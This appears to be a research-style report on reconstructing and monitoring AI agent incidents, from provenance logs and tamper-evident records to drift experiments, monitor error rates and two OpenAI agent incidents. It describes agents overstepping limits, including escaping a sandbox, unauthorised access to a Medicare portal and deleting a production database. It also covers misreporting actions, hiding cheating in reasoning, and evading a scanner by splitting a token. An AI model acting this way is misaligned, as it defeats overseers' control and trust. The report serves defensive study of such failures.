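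| Cause | Where the number first appears | What would support this cause | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | An e-mail from outside | An instruction that does not mention the account | Reruns without the e-mail that still pay the same account |
| Misuse | An employee's instruction | A valid login, and no outside source for the number | Signs that someone else was using her login |
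| Drift | An expired contract in the firm's files | Earlier invoices in the same run for which the agent used the current contract | An instruction to rely on old contracts |

If the number came from memory, the search has to continue in an earlier run. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which the effects of poisoned shared memory looked like misalignment in the model itself. Operators who confuse the two may retrain a model when they need to quarantine its memory. The record of each memory write should therefore include the source of the text.

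Even within one run, the source of an agent's action may be many steps back. *DriftNet* (2026) uses a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent runs, including attacks in which the agent continues its task for several steps before acting on a hidden instruction. A log that kept only the last few steps before each payment would miss the cause.

The agent's visible behaviour can also mislead. *AgentDoG* (2026) gives the example of an agent that recognises a malicious instruction, then adopts the attacker's goal and sends unauthorised messages. Someone who saw only the later steps might mistake the attack for drift. AgentDoG therefore labels the source of the risk separately from the way the agent failed, and an incident record should do the same.

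Suspicious text does not prove that an agent was compromised, either. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) includes a run in which a tool's output contains an injected instruction, but the agent carries out only the user's request. If both the clerk's instruction and the e-mail had contained the number ending 0417, no one could tell from its position in the log which of them had determined the payment.

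A rerun can help to separate them. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuild an incident offline together with a control that lacks only the suspected cause, then run agents many times in both. The effect of the cause is the difference between two rates:

effect = P(harm with the suspected cause) − P(harm without it)

One of their cases comes from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted the production database behind a customer's live site. This reportedly happened because the agent's development work used the same database. In the rebuilt version of the case, current models wiped the data in about half of the runs. When a temporary database replaced the shared one, they wiped the data in none of 15 runs. The purchasing firm could similarly rerun its agent with message 9 and with a copy that lacked the new account number.

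One or two reruns would not be enough. Wang, Alam and colleagues calculate that an agent could do no harm in 15 runs and still have a true harm rate of about 20%. The firm would also need the original run's configuration and tool results, or it would be testing a different agent in a different situation.

The three-way test fails in two cases. In the first, a dishonest employee sends the forged e-mail herself from a private address. The agent's record then suggests that an outsider compromised the agent, and only evidence from elsewhere, such as the mail provider's records, could reveal the misuse. In the second, nobody attacks or misuses the agent, and it keeps to its task. Wang, Alam and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of 72 incidents with real-world harm. In these, the agent did its assigned task but missed an ordinary hazard, such as the shared database. Their sample comes from public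 reports, so the proportion among all incidents may differ. Investigators should still be prepared to conclude that the agent followed a reasonable instruction and that something else, such as the firm's own supplier register, was wrong.

### What the agent wrote about its reasons

Many agents produce text about a task before they act, and Pustozerova and colleagues want firms to save all of it. This text can reveal what an agent intends to do. For example, Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning text contained a plan to cheat by skipping software tests.

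An agent's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its action. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite evidence that penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for investigating systems of several agents, is stricter. It stores an agent's account of its reasoning but never uses that account as evidence that one event caused another.

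The two positions are compatible if investigators use the text to decide where to look. If copy 17 wrote, "Message 9 gives new bank details," they could look at message 9 and use the rerun to test whether it changed the outcome. If it instead wrote, "The new account matches the supplier register," they would know the statement had no basis, because the record contains no call to the register, but they would still not know why the model produced it.

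An agent's later explanation of its actions deserves even less trust. The Replit agent misreported what it had done, which is one reason Wang, Alam and colleagues use ordinary code to inspect the final state of the database. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes a less obvious version of the problem, in which a user asks why the agent acted and gets a fluent answer that omits the stored memory or document that led to the action.

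Researchers are also developing ways to find influential text without asking the agent. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) scores each sentence in a run by how much it contributed to an action. In one case, an agent sent a user's address data to a stranger, and the injected sentence in a retrieved e-mail scored highest. Such a method can only score sentences that were kept in the log.

### Joining records from one run

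The payment record fits in one table only because someone has already assembled it from the separate logs of the agent software, the checker, the sub-agent and the bank connection. Their clocks may not be synchronized, and forty copies of the purchasing agent may be running at once, so an investigator cannot simply sort the entries by time.

Trace identifiers solve this in four steps:

1. When the run starts, the software creates an identifier for it, here 5521.
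2. Each component that does a piece of work writes an entry, known as a span, with its own number.
3. When one component calls another, it sends the run's identifier and its own span number along with the request.
4. The receiving component copies the run's identifier into its entry and stores the caller's span number as the "parent".

An investigator can then collect every entry marked 5521 and rebuild the sequence of calls from the parent numbers, which the record above lists in the "Called from" column.

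OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for such entries. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers operations such as creating or invoking an agent. A companion document on calls to models, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, is marked "Development", so the format may still change. Honeycomb, a monitoring company that uses these formats, requires a shared conversation identifier on every span and tells developers to give each agent in a group a unique name.

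Even when the link between agents is recorded, it can be hard to use without a common field. In *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a developer on the Drupal web-publishing project reports that the software already recorded which agent had called which, but that other programs could find this only by searching for special prefixes in a list of free-form labels.

More fundamentally, parent numbers record which component called which, but not which text influenced a choice. In the table, entries 3 to 6 all have entry 1 as their parent, which doesn't link message 9 to the payment. That link comes from the note in entry 5 that the account number appeared only in message 9. Likewise, as TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out, OpenTelemetry's agent identity fields show which software ran, but not who authorised it or within what limits. A firm has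 to add its own record of the source of each important value and of the delegation chain.

The log must also preserve what each identifier refers to. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two language models trace information in saved banking runs to its sources. One of them, Sonnet, received logs with citation labels but no table linking the labels to records. In 26 of the 28 cases that required the missing link, it named a source without support, though in 22 cases its answer matched the complete record. A correct guess would be little use to the purchasing firm in a dispute, because the firm could not show the other side why message 9 was the source.

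### Joining records across organisations

The firm can make its own components share an identifier, but it cannot make the bank do so. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a common arrangement. Each party records its own part, and requests between them carry a shared trace identifier, the number of the preceding event and the delegation chain. There are four types of record:

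- Interaction records contain instructions, replies and approvals, such as the clerk's request.
- Delegation records contain each grant of authority, such as the sub-agent's permission to make one payment.
- Action records contain what happened at the point where an action took effect, such as the bank's receipt of the transfer request.
- Authorisation transition records contain changes in what an agent may do, such as a higher limit or a revoked permission.

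An auditor can use the time-ordered authorisation transition records to work out what the sub-agent was allowed to do at 09:02, even if someone changed its permissions at 09:10.

The bank's action record is valuable because the firm's agent did not write it. It contains the request as the bank received it. If the firm's log listed the account ending 2296 and the bank's listed the one ending 0417, an auditor would know that the request had changed on the way or that one of the records was false. The shared identifier lets the auditor find the matching pair among thousands of payments. It also reveals something about the firm's internal workflow, so the draft lets the firm replace the delegation chain with a code that only the firm can translate.

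The proposal has no official standing yet. People from Ericsson and the research institute Fraunhofer SIT submitted it to the IETF as individuals in May 2026 and revised it in September under the title *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. In July the IETF declined *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a session to form a working group on the subject. For now, the firm and the bank would have to agree on their own format.

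### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Anyone who can edit a log can falsify the record of a payment. For example, an employee who misused the agent might replace her instruction with a harmless one. Tamper-evident logging makes such a change detectable.

It relies on a hash function, which turns any input into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, but with a good function nobody can feasibly find a different input that produces it. In a hash chain, each new fingerprint covers both the current record and the previous fingerprint:

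h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

A toy function shows how a change affects the chain. The records are three payments of 1,200, 4,800 and 350 euros. The chain starts from h(0) = 0, and each fingerprint h(i) is the remainder when 31 × h(i−1) + the payment is divided by 997.

| Payment | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes 4,800 to 480 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 203 | 203 |
| 4,800 | 126 | 791 |
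| 350 | 268 | 943 |

The third payment is unchanged, but its fingerprint differs because it depends on the second. An auditor who knows that the last fingerprint should be 268 can detect the edit. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256 because anyone could find a way around this one in minutes.

The auditor must get the 268 from somewhere the editor cannot reach, because a person with full control of the log could change the payment, recalculate every later fingerprint and leave a consistent chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a working chain of this kind, states that only a copy of the latest fingerprint held outside the system can expose a complete rewrite. The copy could be kept in storage that does not permit changes or in a public log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) extends a design that periodically publishes the fingerprint on a blockchain. The interval between copies matters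 because someone could still rewrite records added since the last copy without being noticed.

A hash chain is awkward when an outsider needs to verify only one record, because she has to recalculate the chain from that record to the latest fingerprint. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. For four records:

- L1 = H(record 1), L2 = H(record 2), L3 = H(record 3), L4 = H(record 4)
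- A = H(L1, L2) and B = H(L3, L4)
- root = H(A, B)

The firm publishes the root. To prove later that record 3 was in the log, it gives the bank record 3, L4 and A. The bank calculates L3 from the record, then B from L3 and L4, then the root from A and B. If the result matches the published root, record 3 was in the log in exactly that form. The bank never receives the other three records. With about a million records, the proof needs only 20 fingerprints. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites, as an established use of the idea.

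Tamper-evident records add little delay. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, which checks each tool call and writes a signed, hash-chained record of it, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model usually takes seconds to respond. According to *Agent Flight Recorder*, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically but does not require cryptographic tamper evidence.

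### An unaltered log can be incomplete or false

A matching fingerprint proves that a record has not changed since someone published the fingerprint, but not that the record was true when the software wrote it. If copy 17 falsely reported that it had telephoned the supplier, and the log stored this as a fact, the hash chain would preserve the error. A signature also proves which key signed the record, but a compromised component can sign a false record with a genuine key.

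The chain also doesn't show that the log is complete, because it has no fingerprint for an event that the software never recorded. Sardianos and colleagues take this as their main problem, since in current designs "the record is produced by the suspects". They propose recording at five points that an agent has to pass to act: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages to other agents, writes to memory, and delegation. The recording software runs outside the agents' control and numbers the events on each channel in sequence.

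If the recorder at the tool boundary numbers three payments 61, 62 and 63, and someone removes 62 before it reaches the archive, the gap is visible as soon as 63 arrives. But if the last event disappears, the loss stays hidden until the agent acts again. The method also fails if the agent can reach the bank through a channel the recorder does not cover. Sardianos and colleagues therefore want the operator to publish, before the system starts, a signed list of the channels it records and the ones it knows it does not record. A court could then distinguish evidence the operator lost from evidence it never planned to collect. The design has not yet been tested in practice.

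If the software writes an entry only after a tool call finishes, a crash during the call can leave a completed payment without a record. A separate IETF draft on the format of agent audit trails requires an entry before the action executes. With these entries, the firm could look for payment requests with no recorded result and check each with the bank.

The best protection against a false or incomplete log is a second record from a party with different interests. The firm can compare its entry for the 4,800 euros with the bank's, and its copy of message 9 with the mail provider's. Kuehlewind and Birkholz rely on such comparisons, but acknowledge that their scheme cannot handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude. Comparing records also doesn't help when only one party witnessed an event. Neither the bank nor the mail provider could record copy 17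 saving the false account number in its memory, so an investigator has only the firm's log to rely on for that event.

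## Do agents drift, and do monitors notice?

The case for checking agents during a run depends on how often they depart from their tasks in ways nobody foresaw, and on how often monitors detect it. Researchers have studied both questions, mostly in simulations, but they use the word "drift" for several things. An agent may stray from its assigned goal during one long run. It may behave differently from one week to the next because someone has updated its model or prompt. Its permissions may grow, one exception at a time, until it can do things nobody would have approved at the start.

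| What changes | Example in the purchasing firm | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The goal within one run | After forty invoices, the agent pays anything that empties the queue | Experiments in simulated or purpose-built settings |
| The model or prompt | After an update, the agent stops comparing invoices with contracts | A few simulated tests |
| The permissions | A clerk raises the limit for one urgent invoice and nobody lowers it again | Changes in product defaults, but no measurements over time |

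### Goal drift in a simulated fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure goal drift systematically, in *Technical Report*. They had four models manage the portfolio of a fictional investment firm. The system prompt set the agent's goal as either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two. The agent then received invented e-mails and news articles containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to change course. They ran each setting with 20 random seeds and simulated all the trading tools.

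The main score compares the agent's spending with and without this pressure:

drift = φ(baseline) − φ(test)

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that suit its assigned goal. An agent that invests 80% in such stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. If the share rises under pressure, the score is zero.

Every model drifted over 30 trading quarters when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding two sentences that told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal almost eliminated the drift.

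In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Drift increased with the length of the temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without e-mails urging it to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, some of which had a temporary phase of over 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it sold slightly fewer stocks than it should have. All the models were worse at undoing old investments than at choosing new ones. A purchasing agent might similarly stop using a suspect account number but leave it in memory.

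Agents seem to drift because they continue the pattern of what they have already done, more than because the run is long. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. However, most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, a purchasing agent is most at risk when an unusual invoice follows ninety-nine routine ones.

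### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with five newer models and kept GPT-4o mini for comparison. They ran each test with 10 seeds and scored each agent on its current portfolio, so its score could return to zero after a lapse.

| Simulated test | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to change goal | 30 steps | Newer models stayed at or near zero; GPT-4o mini drifted |
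| Takeover of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted | 10 steps after the takeover | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal; Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further |
| Takeover after GPT-4o mini had failed to leave a 32-step temporary goal | 10 steps after the takeover | Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero |
| Replacement of the goal in the system prompt during a run | 15 steps before, 10 after | GPT and Gemini models switched; Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept the old goal |

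Pressure that had made GPT-4o mini drift hardly affected the newer models, but they often drifted when shown a record of another agent's bad decisions. This matters for a firm that starts a batch of invoices with a cheap agent and finishes it with a stronger one. The stronger agent may recognise the correct goal and still fail to carry it out. In the trading runs, several models invested new money correctly but kept the old, unsuitable stocks.

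Inherited drift was weaker in a second simulation, where agents ordered a hospital emergency queue. After a takeover, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for ambiguity than trading does, but they ran these tests with only five seeds. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the models firms use now.

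### Coding agents under pressure

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks closer to ordinary work. GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 wrote code in small projects built for the experiment. Each setting had ten runs, and each run had 12 tasks in random order. The models had a standing instruction to put one value above another, such as speed above security, while the code contained comments in favour of the opposite.

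In one setting, the instruction told the agent to reuse a cached login check because that was faster, but the comments urged it to repeat the check before sensitive operations. GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose with the number of tasks and reached 100% by the ninth. Haiku 4.5 never broke the instruction. Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one of its ten runs, but on every task in that run.

Most of the drift was towards security or privacy, so the agents were disobeying in ways that many reviewers would welcome. A monitor that checks only for harmful actions might not flag this drift. Grok Code Fast 1 also drifted away from privacy, exporting user records without anonymising them after comments complained about lost accuracy.

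Drift and compromise are also hard to tell apart in this experiment. A well-meaning colleague's comments might cause drift, but an attacker who can edit the code could get the same result by inventing a security concern. Without the comments, the agents violated their instructions much less often. Some of the remaining violations appeared to be lapses in following the instruction, since a second check by another model found no sign that the agents had planned them.

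### Forgotten constraints

Agents can also drift because a constraint disappears from the prompt. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) explains that software for shortening long conversations keeps what seems relevant to the task and may drop a safety constraint that has not come up yet. For example, the instruction "ask a clerk before using a new account" might disappear after thirty invoices with no new accounts, just before the forged e-mail arrives. A checker outside the prompt would still have the rule.

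*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much more alarming figures, but they come from 847 simulated workflows based on assumed characteristics of models such as GPT-4. The task success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for systems that had drifted, and detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so even with the published p-values, they cannot establish how often real agents drift.

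Rath's proposed measurements may still be useful. They compare an agent's later behaviour with its first 20 interactions, for instance in how often it uses each tool. A firm could make this comparison from its own logs. A change would be a reason to investigate, but the agent might simply have received a different kind of invoice.

### After an update

Of these experiments, the takeover test, in which a new model continues from an old one's history, is the closest to a model update in the middle of a run. The test in which the goal changed is the closest to a prompt update. Both suggest that a firm should end its current runs before changing the model or prompt. Otherwise the new model may continue the old one's mistake, or the old history may outweigh the new instruction.

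A small change in a prompt's wording can affect how well an agent follows its goal. In Menon and colleagues' takeover test, GPT-5 mini had trouble following its goal when the prompt did not explicitly say that the budget included stocks it already held. When the prompt said so, it followed the goal consistently. Most other models' behavior changed less.

None of this measures how an ordinary update affects an agent that starts a fresh run. The GPT-4o update that made the model overly flattering shows that a supplier can change a model's behaviour by accident, but it is a single case and involved a chatbot rather than an agent. The purchasing firm could test its own agent by running last month's invoices through the old and new versions several times in a sandbox and comparing the payments they propose.

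### Permissions that grow

There is little evidence on whether agents' permissions grow over time. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests models that decide which permissions an agent needs for a task. Claude Haiku withheld at least one necessary permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for RoBERTa-large, a model trained for this job. Haiku kept more tasks running but left more risk from unnecessary permissions. The study measures how well a model makes a single grant, and does not follow an agent for months to see whether exceptions accumulate.

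When a vendor changes a product's defaults, an agent can gain freedom without a decision by the firm that uses it. Claude Code's "auto mode" lets a classifier, instead of the user, approve most actions. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on some subscription plans in August 2026 and on every plan by 12 November. The handbook also says that a main agent in auto mode overrides a sub-agent's own permission setting. Anthropic made these changes deliberately, so they are not drift in the agent's behaviour, but a firm could miss them if it never compares its current settings with the ones it approved.

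### What monitors have to recognise

Goal drift is hard for a monitor to detect. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that it develops gradually from actions that each seem plausible. Checking the final result may reveal the drift only after the agent has done a lot of work, and by then the purchasing agent's payments have gone out.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can estimate if a run will end badly when they see only its opening steps, before anything openly unethical happens. It contains 1,000 trajectories from five areas, including law and cybersecurity. The models struggled with early detection and did worse in reasoning mode. Their estimates also differed from people's.

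Two rates describe a monitor's errors. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) defines them as follows:

- The miss rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor fails to flag. A monitor with a 10% miss rate has a 90% detection rate.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags.

The share of alerts that are false determines how much of a reviewer's time is wasted, and neither rate measures it. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) examined that share in four combinations of monitor and test data, and concluded that good detection meant accepting many alerts about safe runs.

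Test data may also differ from real work. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), a model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results without any tool running, and other models marked where the harm began. Using models spares human annotators from reading harmful material, but a monitor that does well on such data may make different mistakes when it checks an agent handling a firm's invoices.

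### One hundred bad actions in a million

Suppose a firm's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are bad. A monitor detects 90% of the bad actions and has a false alarm rate of 1%. It then produces:

- 100 × 0.90 = 90 real alerts
- 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms
- 10,089 alerts in total

Only 0.9% of the alerts are real, or about one in 112. The monitor is fairly accurate, but there are so many harmless actions that even 1% of them far outnumber the bad ones. In general, if p is the share of actions that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate:

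share of alerts that are real = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

The same monitor would look excellent in a test where half the actions were bad, because 99% of its alerts would be real. If one action in a hundred were bad, 48% of its alerts would be real. To predict its alert load, a firm therefore needs to know the false alarm rate and roughly how rare bad actions are in its own work, as well as the published detection rate.

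It also matters whether the monitor judges single actions or whole runs. If it had a 1% false alarm rate per action and its errors were independent, a harmless run of 200 actions would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Clustered errors would lower that chance. But if the monitor paused the agent at every alert, even a modest false alarm rate per action could make long runs impractical.

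### What a second stage changes

A second check can remove many false alarms, but it will also dismiss some real ones. Claude Code's auto mode provides an example. The blog gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's own measurements of the first stage and of the full system:

| Test set | Error | First stage | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
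| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Compared with the first stage alone, the full system raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than twice as many excessive actions. The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

On the first two test sets, the later check removed about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the correct alerts. If it did the same to the 10,089 alerts above, the firm's workload would change as follows. The last row assumes a person spends five minutes on each alert.

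| | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 9,999 | 471 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 14.5% |
| Bad actions missed | 10 | 20 |
| Human review time | 841 hours | 46 hours |

The firm saves 795 hours of review but lets ten more bad actions through. That may be worthwhile if those actions are misfiled documents, but not if they are large payments. The calculation assumes that the second stage would be as accurate on the firm's alerts as on Anthropic's. If the second stage used the same information as the first and misclassified the same cases, it would remove fewer false alarms.

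People are not necessarily better monitors than models. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that users who are asked to approve actions may do so without paying attention. The blog Hyrax recounts a comparison by the company in which testers who approved commands by hand stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A specialist who reviews alerts all day might do better than a programmer who wants to finish a task, but would also have to find rare real cases among many false ones.

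Anthropic also says, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that its research on actual use suggests auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and had a model grade the severity of the harm. This evidence is self-reported, and any harm that the safety system missed would be absent from the comparison.

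### What OpenAI reports about its own agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems with a model that the company was using internally for long tasks. The account is self-reported, but it covers actual use and includes failures that OpenAI's earlier tests missed.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post the results of a programming benchmark only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions said to submit them publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then submitted the results. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled it while the program ran. A monitor that examined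 one action at a time could have approved each step.

OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. Of the developer reports, this finding is the closest to the goal drift experiments. Training the model to remember better kept it within its instructions for longer, though OpenAI gives no figures for the problem or the improvement.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. The company does not report how many actions there were, the detection rate or the false alarm rate. The model also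 might not attempt the same action again in a replay.

That judgement matters for one of the missed actions, in which the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so it did no harm, but a firm testing its monitor should also count dangerous attempts that fail by luck.

OpenAI restored limited access and said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is encouraging, but the period is short, and the claim depends partly on the new monitor's ability to detect circumvention. OpenAI also described the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative, and was still tuning them to interrupt users less often.

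### The cost of watching

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues that firms should monitor agents in real time where a failure would do the most damage. It bases the need for monitoring on the stakes, whether anyone can undo the action, and what the agent's design lets it do. A payment agent ranks high because transfers are hard to reverse, and higher still if it has lasting memory and chooses its own tools. An agent that summarises meeting notes ranks low. Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring may cost about as much as deploying the agents.

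Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, agree that monitoring is needed but argue that mature infrastructure for it does not exist. Srikumar also co-wrote the Partnership on AI report, so the two works share a line of argument. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that logging every model call and tool call is expensive, that different organisations hold different parts of the data, and that someone who knows the field must judge the alerts. They compare this burden with cybersecurity, where analysts already face thousands of alerts a day.

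The article's figures suggest that the computing needed for monitoring is falling quickly. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations once added more than 20% to the cost of running a model. They say Anthropic cut the extra computing from 23% to about 1% by giving all traffic a light check and reserving the more intensive analysis for the small share that it flags. The lower figure is the better guide to what is now possible, but these classifiers screen a model's outputs, and an agent's trajectory may take more computing to check.

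The saving depends on how much the light check flags:

extra cost = cost of light check + share flagged × cost of thorough check

Suppose the light check adds 0.5% to the agent's computing and a thorough check of all traffic would add 20%. If the light check flags 1% of traffic for the thorough check, the two checks together add 0.7%. If it flags 8.5%, as in the first stage of auto mode, they add 2.2%. False alarms therefore use computing power as well as reviewers' time.

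Monitoring long runs can also take a lot of computation. A monitor that rereads the entire trajectory after each of 200 steps has to process 20,100 steps, compared with 200 if it reads each step once. A short summary of the run would avoid most of this work, but it might omit the early e-mail or forgotten constraint that explains a later payment. A fixed rule that stores a few known facts needs less computation, but it works only if someone has identified the right facts beforehand.

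Srikumar and Nguyen propose two ways to economise that cybersecurity already uses. One is sampling, such as recording one network packet in a thousand. Sampling can reveal broad patterns but is poorly suited to catching rare failures. A random sample of one action in a thousand would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the 100 bad actions in the example above.

Their other proposal, to monitor high-risk work more closely, suits the purchasing firm better. Suppose 20,000 of the million actions are payments, and these include 80 of the 100 bad actions. The original one-stage monitor, applied only to payments, would produce 72 real alerts and 199 false ones, so more than a quarter of its alerts would be real. Reviewing all 271 would take about 23 hours. The monitor would miss the 20 bad actions outside payments, so the firm would need cheaper protection for those, such as tighter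 permissions.

Some critics would rather restrict agents than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions assume someone can predict the failures. That is true of a rule against a particular trick, but a restriction on outcomes, such as the list of approved accounts, requires less foresight. Monitoring is more valuable for harm that nobody can define that precisely, such as a series of payments that are each valid but make no sense together.

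A firm may also lack the data it needs to monitor its agents. In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI found that the software frameworks developers use to build agents do not consistently generate the records that monitoring requires. Even an accurate monitor cannot connect a payment to an e-mail that the framework never recorded.

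## Can an incident be reconstructed from the records?

Even a complete log is only useful if someone can find the cause of a failure in it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested how well language models do this, using logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each log, human annotators named the responsible agent and the step of its decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Models then had to identify both.

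The best results were 53.5% accuracy in finding the agent and 14.2% in finding the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Showing a model the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, while taking it through the log one step at a time worked better for finding the step.

The purchasing firm would need to know both which agent made the decisive error and at which step. In the record of the 4,800-euro payment, that error came at 08:57, when copy 17 saved the false account number, and the money left at 09:02. If a model correctly identified copy 17 but wrongly placed the error at the payment request, the firm might suspend copy 17 and leave the false number in memory for the next copy to use.

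The models in this experiment are old, and newer ones probably do better. But the test was easier than a real investigation because everyone knew the run had failed, each log had one decisive error by definition, and no agent had tried to falsify the log. Accuracy may also overstate the models' ability, since a model can guess correctly without evidence in the log, as one did in Yun and colleagues' banking runs.

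In a real incident, somebody has to notice what happened, connect it to an agent, and tell whoever was affected. Such experiments leave out these steps, but enough has been published about two incidents from the summer of 2026, both involving OpenAI's agents, to follow each step.

### The Medicare portal

In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to find information online about public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. The Australian government tabled these records in parliament on 23 November after a senator requested them.

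The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. Most accounts give the date as 18 June because it was still 18 June in UTC, the time standard that most computer logs use.

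OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or credentials, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

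Nobody in Australia noticed the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the access only after the Hugging Face incident in July, when it searched the records of what Information Age describes as billions of evaluation and training runs. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August.

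This is good evidence for keeping detailed records, because without the stored runs the access would probably never have been discovered. It also shows how long a record can go unread. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times (*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, 2026) that tests should examine the methods agents use as well as whether they complete their tasks. Scoring only the agent's final figures on medical spending would have given testers no reason to flag this run.

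### An e-mail to a public inbox

OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day. They found the e-mail at 2.12 p.m. on 11 September, began validating it on Monday 14 September and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after the e-mail. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, adds that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. The government announced the breach two days later.

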